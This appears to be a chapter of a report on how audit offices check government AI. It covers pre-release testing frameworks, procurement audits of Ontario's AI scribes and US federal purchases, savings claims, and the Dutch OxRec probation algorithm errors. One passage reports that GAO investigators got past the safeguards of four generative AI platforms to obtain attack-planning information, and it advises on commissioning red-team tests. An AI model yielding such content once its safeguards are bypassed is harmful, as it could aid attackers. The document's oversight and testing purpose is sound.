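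The centre's tests may still be good, and some people hope that closer ties to the White House will bring it more money. But if the government cites a centre that answers to the White House to support a claim that a model is safe, auditors have to check that nobody there changed the conclusions. To do that, they would need more than a published summary. They would need the original test records and private interviews with the staff who ran the tests.

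### Commissioning new tests

If no existing test fits, an audit office can commission its own. The testers should work on the system the ministry actually uses, with its instructions, documents and filters, and should be free to choose how they attack it. They should record every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones, so that auditors can report how much effort it took to produce each failure in the system. To test an agent, they need a copy of the system with invented records and no connection to the live system.

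GAO has shown that an audit office can do some of this testing itself. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), its investigators reported bypassing the safeguards of the four most used generative AI platforms and obtaining information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO did this as part of a performance audit, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

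A single successful bypass refutes a claim that nobody can get past a safeguard. It doesn't establish how often people succeed, or whether a government's own installation with extra filters would fail in the same way. If a team commissioned to test the safeguard finds no way past it, auditors should report how long the team tried and what it was allowed to do, because failure after two days is much weaker evidence than failure after three months.

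### The US framework for testing frontier models

In August 2026 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models. But it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act.

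On 30 October the White House refused to release any of its 30 records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official list of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. They consist of the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, a draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal deliberations, among other grounds.

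GAO would have a better chance than Protect Democracy of seeing these records, because its right to agency records doesn't depend on the Freedom of Information Act. The president or the director of OMB could still issue a certificate that stops GAO from suing for internal deliberations. The government argued that the framework and the draft order were internal deliberations, but it didn't make that argument for the 28 messages. To keep the messages from GAO, the government would probably need to rely on a specific statute or the exception for foreign intelligence. A legal fight with the White House could take years, so GAO might do better to begin with the Commerce Department and the Treasury, which were also parties to the case.

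If GAO got the documents, it could easily establish what the framework requires. It could then list the advanced models that companies have released since August and check which ones the government tested, for how long, and what officials did with the results. With good records, it could verify most of these claims about process.

Judging the tests themselves would be harder. GAO could ask outside experts to review the methods and repeat a sample of tests, and could compare the testers' conclusions with any incidents after release. It might not get access to the companies' records, because a voluntary framework may not give it the power to subpoena them. The White House task force has referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, but GAO would have to read it to know whether it would help with access.

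GAO probably couldn't establish whether the framework had made anyone safer, because companies test their models anyway and nobody knows what they would have released without the framework.

If officials refused to hand over the records, GAO could report the refusal to Congress. The administration also hasn't explained how it checks that companies keep the voluntary safety promises they made in September, and GAO could ask. If officials have no plan for checking, GAO can say so without revealing secrets.

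If GAO did see the framework but couldn't publish it, it would have to word a favourable conclusion carefully. "Agencies followed the framework" means little to readers who don't know how much testing, if any, the framework requires. GAO could give Congress the details in a classified report, but the public version would need to at least describe what the government had agreed to test. Otherwise, the public would have to take the framework's value on trust.

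## Checking how AI was bought and whether it paid

Audit offices are better able to check how a government bought its AI than to check the algorithms themselves. They have examined public purchases for far longer, and the rules for buying fairly are mostly written down. Auditors also have a right to see the agency's records of a purchase, including the tender, bids, score sheets, contract and invoices.

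A ministry can follow every purchasing rule and still buy a poor tool, but its records usually show whether it had good reason to think the tool would work.

### What auditors can check at each stage

| Stage | Main records | What auditors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | Business case, market research | Whether officials described the problem before they chose AI, and measured how well the old method worked |
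| Inviting bids | Tender, scoring rules | Whether the scoring favours what users need, and whether officials fixed it before they saw the bids |
| Choosing a supplier | Bids, score sheets, evaluators' notes | Whether the scores add up and the evidence supports them |
| Agreeing terms | Contract, amendments | Whether the ministry can test the system, keep its data and leave |
| Using the system | Acceptance tests, performance reports, invoices | Whether the ministry got what it paid for, and what it did if it didn't |
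| Renewing or leaving | Renewal decision, notice dates | Whether officials looked at results and alternatives before paying again |

Auditors can often learn a lot from dates. If officials at the housing ministry wrote the business case for the rent-support tool a week after signing the contract, they were justifying a decision they had already made. Auditors can also easily recheck score sheets by adding up the points again, then change the weights to see whether a different supplier would have won.

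Agencies sometimes acquire AI without stating a need for it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration (GSA) bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot with it because the supplier offered one. If an agency never said what a chatbot was for, auditors have little to measure it against.

By the time a contract comes up for renewal, the ministry may have little choice but to stay, because leaving would mean losing data or rebuilding other systems. In June 2026 a committee of British MPs urged the government to use a 2027 break clause to end the NHS's data platform contract with the American company Palantir early. The MPs were worried about the public sector's dependence on a few suppliers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026).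 Auditors can ask well before a renewal or break date whether anyone has worked out what leaving would cost.

### Ontario's medical note-taking tools

The Ontario audit that covered the province's facial recognition service also examined how the province chose "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, ran the competition in consultation with the health ministry, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. It approved 20 suppliers. Doctors can buy from them or use other tools.

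In the first stage, suppliers attested that they met certain requirements. In the second, Supply Ontario scored them out of 530 points, and they needed 371 to pass. The Auditor General of Ontario published the maximum for each criterion and the average score of the approved suppliers:

| Criterion | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
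| Security controls, assessments and audit reports | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, such as price and training | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |

A supplier's presence in Ontario, including its ownership and headquarters location, counted for 30% of the score, while the accuracy of its notes counted for 4%. No criterion in this stage had a minimum score, so a supplier with no points for accuracy, bias or security could still have scored 407 and passed. A supplier with no points for its presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to reach 371.

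Auditors generally can't object to a province's decision to favour local companies. But they can show legislators that, in this case, the policy took the place of evidence about whether the tools worked.

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every supplier the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The suppliers ran the recordings through their tools and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed. They found errors in the notes from all 20 approved suppliers:

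- Nine tools invented content. Some notes stated that there were "no masses found", or suggested a referral for therapy, when nobody in the recording had mentioned it.
- Twelve recorded wrong information, naming a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six did so in both.

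The suppliers produced these notes offline, with nobody from the buying side watching, and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. A supplier could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, or corrected the notes by hand. The auditors didn't report that any supplier had done so, but if one did, its notes would make its tool look better than it was.

There was even less evidence on security and bias. Eleven of the 20 suppliers provided no third-party security report or certificate, and five provided no assessments of security threats and privacy risks. The tender had allowed bidders to give a date for sending these documents instead. When security reports arrived, the evaluators checked whether they were on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether they covered the risks of AI. Supply Ontario accepted suppliers' word that patient data stayed in Canada.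 It asked them to describe their procedures for addressing bias but did not require test results.

### Whose test it was

The auditors examined Supply Ontario's own evaluation of the note-taking tools and reported what its evaluators had written, but did not test the tools themselves. Some press coverage did not make clear that the findings came from this evaluation. Toronto Life's *AI tools used in Ontario doctors offices are hallucinating inaccurate patient details* reported that tools used by doctors had recorded patient information incorrectly, but the patients in the two recordings were simulated.

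In contrast, the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that the errors had occurred while the province was reviewing the tools, not in medical appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is correct, but it is an odd defence of the review, since the province then approved all 20 suppliers.

Two recordings are also too few to show how often a tool makes mistakes. A tool that makes a serious error in one of every three consultations would make none in two consultations about 44% of the time. The results are good evidence that errors were common across these tools, but not that any one tool was better than another.

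Critics objected that the tools were out of date. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), said it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that every serious user expects a doctor to check the notes. Newer versions are probably better, so nine in 20 is not a reliable figure for the share of today's tools that invent content. The age of the tested versions is not entirely clear. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting where the Auditor General presented the audit, describes the findings as applying to tools in use through summer 2025.

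Falk also complained that the audit covered only how the government had bought the tools, not how doctors use them now. But the auditors had set out to examine the purchase, and newer software doesn't excuse how Supply Ontario ran it. Its own evaluators had recorded the errors before it approved the suppliers, but its scoring gave those errors little weight. The tools may have improved since, but Supply Ontario's process gave it no good way to tell which ones.

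Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two doctors who use AI scribes, also think the headlines missed the main point. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the most significant finding was that the agency relied on what suppliers said about themselves. Doctors had been assured that the approved tools met provincial requirements, and many would reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked.

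The auditors could have answered Falk's objection with fairly little work by playing the same two recordings to the current version of each tool. Medical experts would have had only 40 notes to assess. That would still have been too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to show whether the worst mistakes persisted.

### When suppliers vouch for themselves

Letting suppliers attest that they meet a requirement can be sensible, because checking every document from every bidder is expensive. A buyer can use attestations to narrow the field and then verify the winners' statements before signing, but Supply Ontario largely skipped the verification.

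Auditors can ask what evidence the buyer had for each attestation when it relied on it. If a supplier stated that patient data stayed in Canada, for example, they can ask whether anyone saw its hosting contract. They can also ask what would happen to the supplier if the statement were false. A supplier that could lose the contract and have to repay money has a reason to be careful. If nobody checks and the contract sets no penalty, the statement is very weak evidence.

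Third-party reports are better, but buyers have to read them. The main one in Ontario's competition was a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality work as intended. A company could get an excellent report even if its tool writes down the wrong drug.

Supply Ontario accepted most of the recommendations. It will set minimum scores for future AI purchases and require bias test results, and its current scribe contracts now require annual SOC 2 reports. It promised only to "consider" live demonstrations. These are feasible, because a later national programme, which offered funded licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, used them to choose suppliers.

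Supply Ontario refused to give more weight to security, accuracy and bias, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave them enough. That argument isn't convincing, because suppliers could satisfy the mandatory requirements by attestation. Minimum scores may matter more than weights. If Supply Ontario had required 15 of the 20 points for accuracy, a supplier with the average score of 12 would have failed.

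### GAO's review of federal purchases

GAO's April 2026 review covered the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs (VA) and Commerce, as well as GSA. GAO studied 13 purchases in depth, none of them at Commerce, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. It chose the 13 for variety, so they don't represent federal AI purchases as a whole.

GAO also interviewed officials about what had gone wrong. It kept the problems that most of the five agencies raised, grouped them under six headings and confirmed that all five had faced each one:

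- **Expertise.** VA officials struggled to set criteria for choosing the supplier of a tool that helps assess benefit claims, because they had too few technical experts.
- **Data rights.** The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used AI to assess disaster damage from aerial images, but couldn't share the results with state partners because it hadn't secured the rights.
- **Speed.** VA leaders said an ordinary contract could take two years to award.
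- **Requirements.** The Department of Defense first funded Maven, which looks for possible military targets in images, without well-defined requirements. Officials then found they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables.
- **Testing.** To save time, FEMA bought a planning tool through an existing contract, whose terms didn't let it require the supplier to test the tool after the award.
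- **Price.** One proposal for targeting software would have cost the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees. The Army turned it down.

Much of this evidence is testimony from officials, who may find it easier to blame slow rules than their own planning. The contracts provide a partial check, since auditors can see whether they grant a right to share data. GAO didn't test whether the 13 systems worked.

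GAO's main criticism was that Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. Officials said their agencies' policies didn't require it. In January 2023, VA retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Nobody documented the lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide.

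FEMA lost useful information in a similar way. Its staff noticed that the damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier about these limitations but didn't document them. FEMA later extended its use of the supplier by 12 months, but had stopped using the system by February 2026.

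These gaps hurt auditors as well as buyers, because an agency's written explanation of why it dropped a tool would be good evidence about similar tools. GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to record lessons and send them to a shared GSA collection. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

Some teams had learned from experience. Maven's officials began awarding small contracts to several suppliers so they could test the products before committing to a large purchase. For USAi, which gives federal staff access to several companies' models, GSA decided to pay for use instead of buying licences because it didn't expect most employees to use the service much.

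### What US rules require in an AI contract

OMB's April 2025 guidance contains the main federal rules on buying AI. GAO's account of that guidance covers data and testing, two of the things auditors most need, in some detail.

Agencies must include data terms that set out what the government owns, what the supplier owns and how the supplier may use government data. The terms must also address privacy and the risk of lock-in to one supplier. Tenders should encourage bidders to offer data and models that the agency can move elsewhere.

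OMB tells agencies to include testing requirements in their contracts and encourages them to test systems before awarding a contract. Agencies should also be able to monitor performance throughout the contract. If they run an independent evaluation, the supplier shouldn't have access to the test data, which should be as close as possible to the data the system will handle in use.

GAO's summary of the guidance doesn't list a general requirement that suppliers give notice before changing a model, so auditors should look for a notice clause in each contract. Without one, the agency may not know when it needs to test again, which makes a right to test less useful.

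OMB's guidance instructs agencies, not suppliers, so the government can insist on a test only if the contract gives it that right. GAO's review can't show whether the guidance has worked, because all 44 contracts and agreements it analysed predate the guidance, and agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their policies. Auditors could find out by reading, say, 50 AI contracts that agencies have signed since then and counting how many include each right.

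The US Defense Department can buy AI through "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from federal purchasing regulations and let officials decide which protections to include. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Suppliers of commercial products generally don't have to certify their costs, so auditors can compare the price with what other customers pay but may not be able to tell how much of it is profit.

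### Rebuilding a savings claim

Invoices show what a ministry paid for its AI, but not how much money the AI saved. Auditors have to calculate the savings from how long the work took before the AI was introduced, how much time the system saves, what staff did with that time, and the full cost of the system.

Suppose the housing ministry claims that its letter-writing assistant saves each of 500 caseworkers 30 minutes a day. Over 220 working days a year, that is 55,000 hours, worth £1.65 million at £30 an hour. The claim comes from a survey in which staff estimated how much time they saved.

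The auditors start with the baseline. Computer records show that a letter used to take 20 minutes and now takes 16. Caseworkers write five a day, so they save 20 minutes, but they spend five of those minutes correcting letters that come back with mistakes. The real saving is 15 minutes a day, half the claimed amount. If the ministry also simplified its letters that year, some of the saving may not come from the AI, and the auditors would need to compare offices that had the assistant with similar ones that didn't.

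They then ask where the time went and add up the costs:

| | Hours a year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's claim | 55,000 | £1,650,000 |
| Time actually saved | 27,500 | £825,000 |
| Of which: fewer hours from temporary staff | 5,000 | £150,000 |
| Of which: more applications decided | 10,000 | £300,000 |
| Of which: no traceable use | 12,500 | £375,000 |
| Full cost, including licences, training, security and checks | | £350,000 |

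Only the £150,000 for temporary staff is a cash saving, so the assistant costs £200,000 a year more than it saves. If the auditors also count the extra applications, its benefits exceed its costs by £100,000. The untraced time may have done some good, perhaps by giving tired staff a break, but it didn't give the ministry money to spend. These results are more useful to parliament than the £1.65 million figure, and the auditors should report the cash result separately.

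Canada's national programme for AI scribes shows how much the third step matters. In an independent evaluation, about three-quarters of clinicians reported saving time. About half of that group used the time for other administrative or clinical work, and about a fifth, or only around 15% of all the clinicians, used it to see or take on more patients. The tools may still be worth buying, since about 80% of clinicians reported much less mental strain, but a government that pays doctors for each visit would then spend more.

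A department that introduces AI before measuring what a service costs may never be able to prove that the AI saved money, even if it did. The National Audit Office's *Improving government's productivity through better cost information* (2025) explains that departments need cost information to identify inefficient services and judge where digital technology could help. Markson (2025) reported in *NAO* that some departments and public bodies don't know what their services cost. In his 2026 annual speech, Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, urged departments to combine AI with openness about costs (Government Transformation, *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*, 2026).

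### The £45 billion

The British government's largest savings claim for digital technology and AI comes from its January 2025 *State of digital government review*. The review estimated "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" of more than £45 billion a year, or 4-7% of public sector spending. The consultancy Bain & Company delivered the review, according to The Stack's *HMG sees 45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*.

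Ministers explained the calculation that April. A government digital unit had analysed central government, the NHS and the police, and officials scaled up its findings to the whole public sector, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. Automating routine tasks accounted for £36 billion and moving services online for £4 billion. The rest came from reducing fraud, but the figures for that differ. In a parliamentary answer reported in Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*, one minister put it at £10 billion, which brings the total to £50 billion. A later note put it at £6 billion, which brings the total to £46 billion.

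The same answer said that a "sizable proportion" of the benefits would be cashable, but gave no figure. It also said that achieving the benefits would take substantial investment. The £45 billion therefore combines cash savings with time saved, and leaves out at least part of the cost. Computer Weekly reported that a former head of AI in government called the figure "a guess".

The Treasury was cautious too. When an MP asked in mid-2025 why the 2025 Spending Review had left out the figure of £45 billion a year, a Treasury minister replied that it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). A year later, the National Audit Office's press notice, *Effective government workforce planning is key to delivering productive resilient and affordable*, described the same figure as what the "government expects", not as a potential benefit.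 The auditors were only relaying the government's view, but a reader could easily assume they had checked the figure.

The report behind that notice, the National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026), shows that all 17 main departments had promised savings from workforce changes between 2026-27 and 2028-29. Most expected AI and other digital tools to provide some of them. But their published plans don't explain how they reached the figures, and the auditors warned that departments might be using inconsistent methods. They asked the Treasury to issue guidance on how to estimate savings from digital technology and report those achieved. The Treasury will need this guidance soon, because the 2027 Spending Review will return to departments' efficiency savings.

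The report also allows a rough check on the size of the claim. Public sector staff cost £260 billion in 2024-25, so £36 billion from automating routine tasks is equivalent to about 14% of the pay bill, or one job in seven. At the end of 2025, the civil service had 555,000 staff, its highest number since 2006. The estimate could still be right, because it was for the long term and some of the gain could come as better services instead of fewer staff. But if much of the saving were cash, it would be easy to see in the accounts.

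No auditor can confirm the £45 billion today, because it is an estimate of what full digitisation could achieve. But auditors could examine the original analysis to check how much of each job it treated as routine, and whether findings from government offices, hospitals and police forces also apply to schools and local councils. They could then take a random sample of the AI savings departments say they have already made and recalculate each one. If they could trace only £2 in every £10 of the claimed savings, the Treasury would have a good idea of how far to discount the rest.

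## What happens after the report, and who else can check

Most audit offices can recommend remedies but can't order them. If auditors find that the housing ministry overstated its savings or never repeated its bias test, the ministry decides whether to adopt their recommendations, and the legislature decides how hard to press the ministry to act.

Most of the pressure on governments after a report is public. Legislators question officials at hearings, which can work, as it did when British MPs pressed for the fairness results on the Universal Credit model. Governments also publish replies accepting or rejecting the recommendations, and auditors later check whether ministries carried out the ones they accepted.

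The Dutch annual audits show how quickly follow-up can start. On 21 May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit criticised the slow handling of criminal cases. At a hearing on 11 June, the government promised to report progress that autumn and every six months afterwards, and a letter in Tweede Kamer (2025) shows that it kept the first deadline. MPs can check whether ministers keep a dated promise, but a progress report by ministers is still self-attestation until the auditors return to check it.

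### What became of GAO's 35 recommendations

In its December 2023 review of AI at federal agencies, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. GAO reported that by July 2025, OMB, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Transportation had together carried out four of them, and the other 16 agencies had carried out none.

These four recommendations were modest, and none required anyone to change or test an AI system. According to GAO's public status list, the personnel office completed two with a single memorandum about programmes that rotate staff between agencies. The Transportation Department reviewed its powers to regulate AI and sent OMB its plans. The fourth recommendation asked OMB for a public roadmap of its AI guidance. GAO counted it as done because of an executive order issued in October 2023, two months before GAO published its review. President Trump rescinded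 that order in January 2025.

Fifteen of the 35 recommendations asked agencies to correct their AI inventories, and all 15 were still open. The agencies' responses varied:

- Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs sent GAO newer inventories, which still had gaps.
- Transportation sent one that followed the previous year's instructions.
- The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but didn't provide a copy.
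- Agriculture, Energy, Interior and NASA promised to finish by the end of 2024.
- Health and Human Services agreed with the recommendation, but GAO had heard nothing more by July 2024.

The figure of four out of 35 probably understates what agencies did. GAO closes a recommendation only after seeing evidence. The latest updates on its list date from 2024, and agencies have published new inventories since. Another recommendation stayed open because OMB had met most of it but hadn't given agencies a template. Still, GAO found duplicates and empty fields in the 2024 inventories, so agencies hadn't fixed the problem everywhere.

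If an agency doesn't act, auditors can ask the legislature to compel it. In October 2026 GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the Department of Defense to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations. Unwillingness may not be the only obstacle, since the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

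Counting completed recommendations also gives a memo about staff rotation the same weight as the repair of a harmful system. Where auditors measured a result the first time, they should measure it again. For example, if they found that the rent-support tool wrongly flagged 12.5% of honest tenants born abroad, they should calculate the new percentage a year later, not just confirm that the ministry retrained the tool.

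### How old the evidence is

By the time an audit office publishes, its evidence is usually months old:

| Audit | Date of the evidence | Published | Gap | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO on 23 agencies' AI inventories | Year to September 2022 | December 2023 | 14 months | The president had issued a new order on AI |
| GAO on the IRS's AI inventory | June 2025 | March 2026 | 9 months | The IRS had a new public inventory and planned to add seven uses |
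| UK National Audit Office on benefit fraud | Year to March 2025, for the model's fairness | October 2025 | 7 months | The department had promised to retrain the model |
| Auditor General of Canada on the tax agency | Test calls, February to May 2025 | October 2025 | 5 months | The agency upgraded its chatbot within weeks |

Auditors need some of this time to analyse the evidence and let the audited body correct mistakes. The delay also matters less for some findings than for others. If a ministry signed a contract without the right to test its system, that remains true until the contract changes. Likewise, the age of Ontario's medical note-taking tools didn't weaken the finding that the province had checked them poorly. But a chatbot's accuracy rate can be out of date the day after an update.

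Auditors can reduce the harm from delay by warning people early, as the VA's inspector general did about the department's chat tools. If the audit includes a test, they can also rerun part of it shortly before publication so that readers know whether the result still holds.

### Annual checks and one-off studies

The Dutch auditors examine a few algorithms each year as part of their regular audits of the ministries, so they don't have to give up a study of hospitals or railways to make room for one on algorithms. Parliament debates the results on a fixed timetable, and officials know that the auditors will be back next year. A one-off study, however, allows more depth. The Canadian auditors had time to make 167 test calls, whereas an annual check of several algorithms probably has to rely more on documents and interviews.

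Annual checks also cover only a small share of systems. Dutch public bodies reported 120 AI systems in use in 2024. If auditors chose five at random each year, a given system would have about a 19% chance of being audited within five years. Choosing by risk, as the Dutch do, makes better use of auditors' time, but occasionally choosing some at random would stop officials from assuming that a supposedly low-risk system will never be audited.

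Yearly follow-up doesn't guarantee progress. The Dutch benefits service was still using its unregistered algorithm 19 months after the auditors criticised it, and the British office's yearly coverage of the Universal Credit model became less informative between 2023 and 2024. An office could get much of the benefit of both approaches by checking several systems briefly each year and testing one of them thoroughly.

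### Readiness instead of results

In March 2026, 12 European audit offices published a joint audit of how ready their governments were for AI. EUROSAI, the European branch of INTOSAI, describes the process in *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026). Israel's office coordinated the project. The participants chose nine topics by vote, including national strategies, budgets, data, security and staffing, and turned them into 92 questions. Some offices could not get answers to every question.

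Fewer than half of the countries reported a clearly defined AI budget. All had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. Every country was short of AI experts. Governments tended to measure their AI projects by efficiency and didn't consistently monitor how well the systems performed.

The joint audit compared countries' preparations. It did not test whether particular systems were accurate, fair or safe, so a country could do well on all nine topics while its tax chatbot gave wrong answers. The focus on preparations is understandable because auditors can ask about strategies and budgets in any country, whatever their legal powers, without access to a model. Advice on readiness is also most useful before a government has bought much AI, although many governments had bought a good deal by 2026.

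Some of the percentages come from very few countries. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) reports that 86% of countries named data leaks as the main threat, 63% had problems with incompatible systems and 30% had mandatory cybersecurity protocols and systematic training. With no more than 12 countries, these percentages can only be six out of seven, five out of eight and three out of ten. One more country could have changed the first two by several percentage points. Readers also can't trace every answer to a national report, because five of the 12 offices had not confirmed that they would publish one.

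Follow-up will take years here too. Lithuania's government has carried out some of its auditors' earlier AI recommendations but has scheduled others for 2028 to 2030.

### Who will do the testing

Audit offices tend to choose subjects their staff can handle, and most have few people who can test a model. The OECD consulted 15 audit institutions for *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* and found that limited in-house technical expertise was one of the main obstacles to using AI in their own work. Many had pilot projects, but few of these were ready for wider use. The OECD did not study how well these offices audit other people's AI, but that work would probably require many of the same specialists.

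The UK's National Audit Office plans to phase in the auditing of AI, according to its 2026 AI strategy. It intends to complete a few case studies on government AI in 2026-27. From 2027 to 2029 it expects to consider AI routinely where it affects services, financial management or major programmes. It doesn't expect to have established methods for auditing AI as a normal part of its work until 2030 to 2035. In the meantime, it will set up a working group on the subject, train all its staff and develop specialist expertise.

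This is a realistic plan for training people, but it is slow compared with the growth of AI in government. If the number of AI systems in British departments grew by 70% a year, as it did in US agencies in 2025, it would be about eight times as high in 2030 as in 2026. The office also uses an increase in the number of AI audits as one measure of success, but sets no target, so going from one audit a year to two would be enough.

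GAO is further ahead in testing, since its investigators have bypassed the safeguards of commercial AI platforms. But its *AI Strategy* (2026) mostly covers GAO's own use of AI. GAO rates itself "foundational" or "developing", the lower two of three levels, in all five areas it assessed.

Small audit offices could share specialists. Many governments buy the same few general-purpose models, so one team could design a test that a dozen offices adapt to their own laws and languages. The 12 European offices have already agreed on questions. They could next choose one product, test it in each country, and publish the results together.

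### Comfort without knowledge

The best-known critique of this approach is *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, a British accounting scholar. Power argued that auditors had come to check organisations' control systems more than the work itself, and that organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. The public could then feel reassured without learning much about what the organisations did. The German Marshall Fund has raised a similar concern about AI in its warning about "audit-washing".

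In September 2024, GAO reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 management and personnel requirements it examined from the October 2023 executive order on AI. The finding was accurate, and Congress had good reason to want it. But it didn't show whether any AI system worked, and the order was revoked four months later.

A defender of auditing could answer that much of what auditors have reported about government AI is troubling, including wrong tax answers in Canada and untracked police alerts in the Netherlands. Without audits, the public would have had to rely mostly on the governments' own statements.

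This answer is persuasive for audits that could have found problems with the system itself. When an audit reaches a favourable conclusion, readers can ask what findings would have made it unfavourable. Wrong answers would have done so in the Canadian test calls, whereas only a missed administrative step would have in GAO's review of the 13 requirements.

### The Dutch probation service's algorithm

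Three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders. Since 2018 their staff have used OxRec, a statistical tool from Oxford University that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend within two years. It uses 13 facts about the person, such as age, sex and drug use, and rates the risk as low, medium or high. Staff used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

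The justice ministry's inspectorate investigated between January and October 2025. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), published that February, describes three errors in the probation service's software:

- It had swapped the formulas for people in custody and people not in custody, so it scored the first group too low and the second too high.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in custody as if they had not been in custody. For them, the two mistakes cancelled out.
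- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when predicting general reoffending, so it scored people with those problems too low.

The inspectors compared the program code, the design documents and the record of software versions, and established that all three errors dated from the 2018 launch. They also found problems with how the service had adapted the tool. The tool's weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, the Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 facts were different, and the software assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness.

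The inspectors measured the combined effect by running simulated combinations of answers through the tool, both as the service used it and as its developers intended. The risk category for general reoffending differed in about 21% of cases (too low in 14%, too high in 7%). For violent reoffending, it differed in about 6%. These shares come from simulations, so they could be higher or lower among the people the service actually assessed.

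The faulty version of the Dutch probation service's risk assessment algorithm gave a different result from the intended version 20% of the time. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) misread this figure as the rate of failed predictions, reporting that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". Even the intended version predicts only moderately well. In a Dutch validation study, it scored 0.68 on a common measure of accuracy, which means it gives a person who reoffended a higher score than one who didn't 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

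Nobody knows how many sentences the errors affected. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OxRec score, and staff's final assessments matched the tool's in 78% of cases, but staff might often have reached the same assessment without it. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) says it is impossible to reconstruct what staff would otherwise have advised. That is true, but the probation service could recalculate old scores wherever it still has the answers, find the people whose category changes, and review the files of those still in prison or under supervision.

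### What a general audit might have missed

An auditor who read only the documents about OxRec could not have discovered the swapped formulas. The auditor would have approved of much about the tool, since academics had developed it and published the formulas, researchers had tested it on Dutch data, and a human always made the final assessment. A careful auditor would also have noticed that the service had no privacy assessment for the tool and no plan to validate it regularly.

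A check of average results might have missed the errors too, because scores too high for one group partly offset scores too low for another. The inspectors had the time and skill to read the code, and knew the service well enough to see that its clients differed from Swedish prisoners.

Still, finding the main error didn't require special access. Since the formulas were public, an auditor with a spreadsheet could have recalculated ten real scores and seen that the results didn't match. The same check would work for many of the simpler algorithms governments use.

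The inspectorate couldn't make the service act quickly either. It told the managers about its first findings in July 2025. They corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. The ministry said a responsible pause needed careful preparation. At the usual rate, staff would have used the tool about 25,000 more times in those seven months. An MP asked about the errors the day after publication, and *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) contains the government's answers of 4 March. The ministry expected to report on the improvements in autumn 2026.

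### How other checkers compare

Several other bodies can examine government AI, and their strengths differ. The details vary by country, but the usual pattern is:

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Strong for agencies, weaker for suppliers | Strong on evidence and spending, often short of AI specialists | High | Can demand records but only recommend changes |
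| Inspectorate | Strong within its field | Knows the service closely | Often part of the ministry it inspects | Varies; it could only recommend changes to OxRec |
| US inspector general | Strong within one agency | Knows the agency closely | Works inside the agency; the president can remove many of them | Can subpoena company records but only recommend changes |
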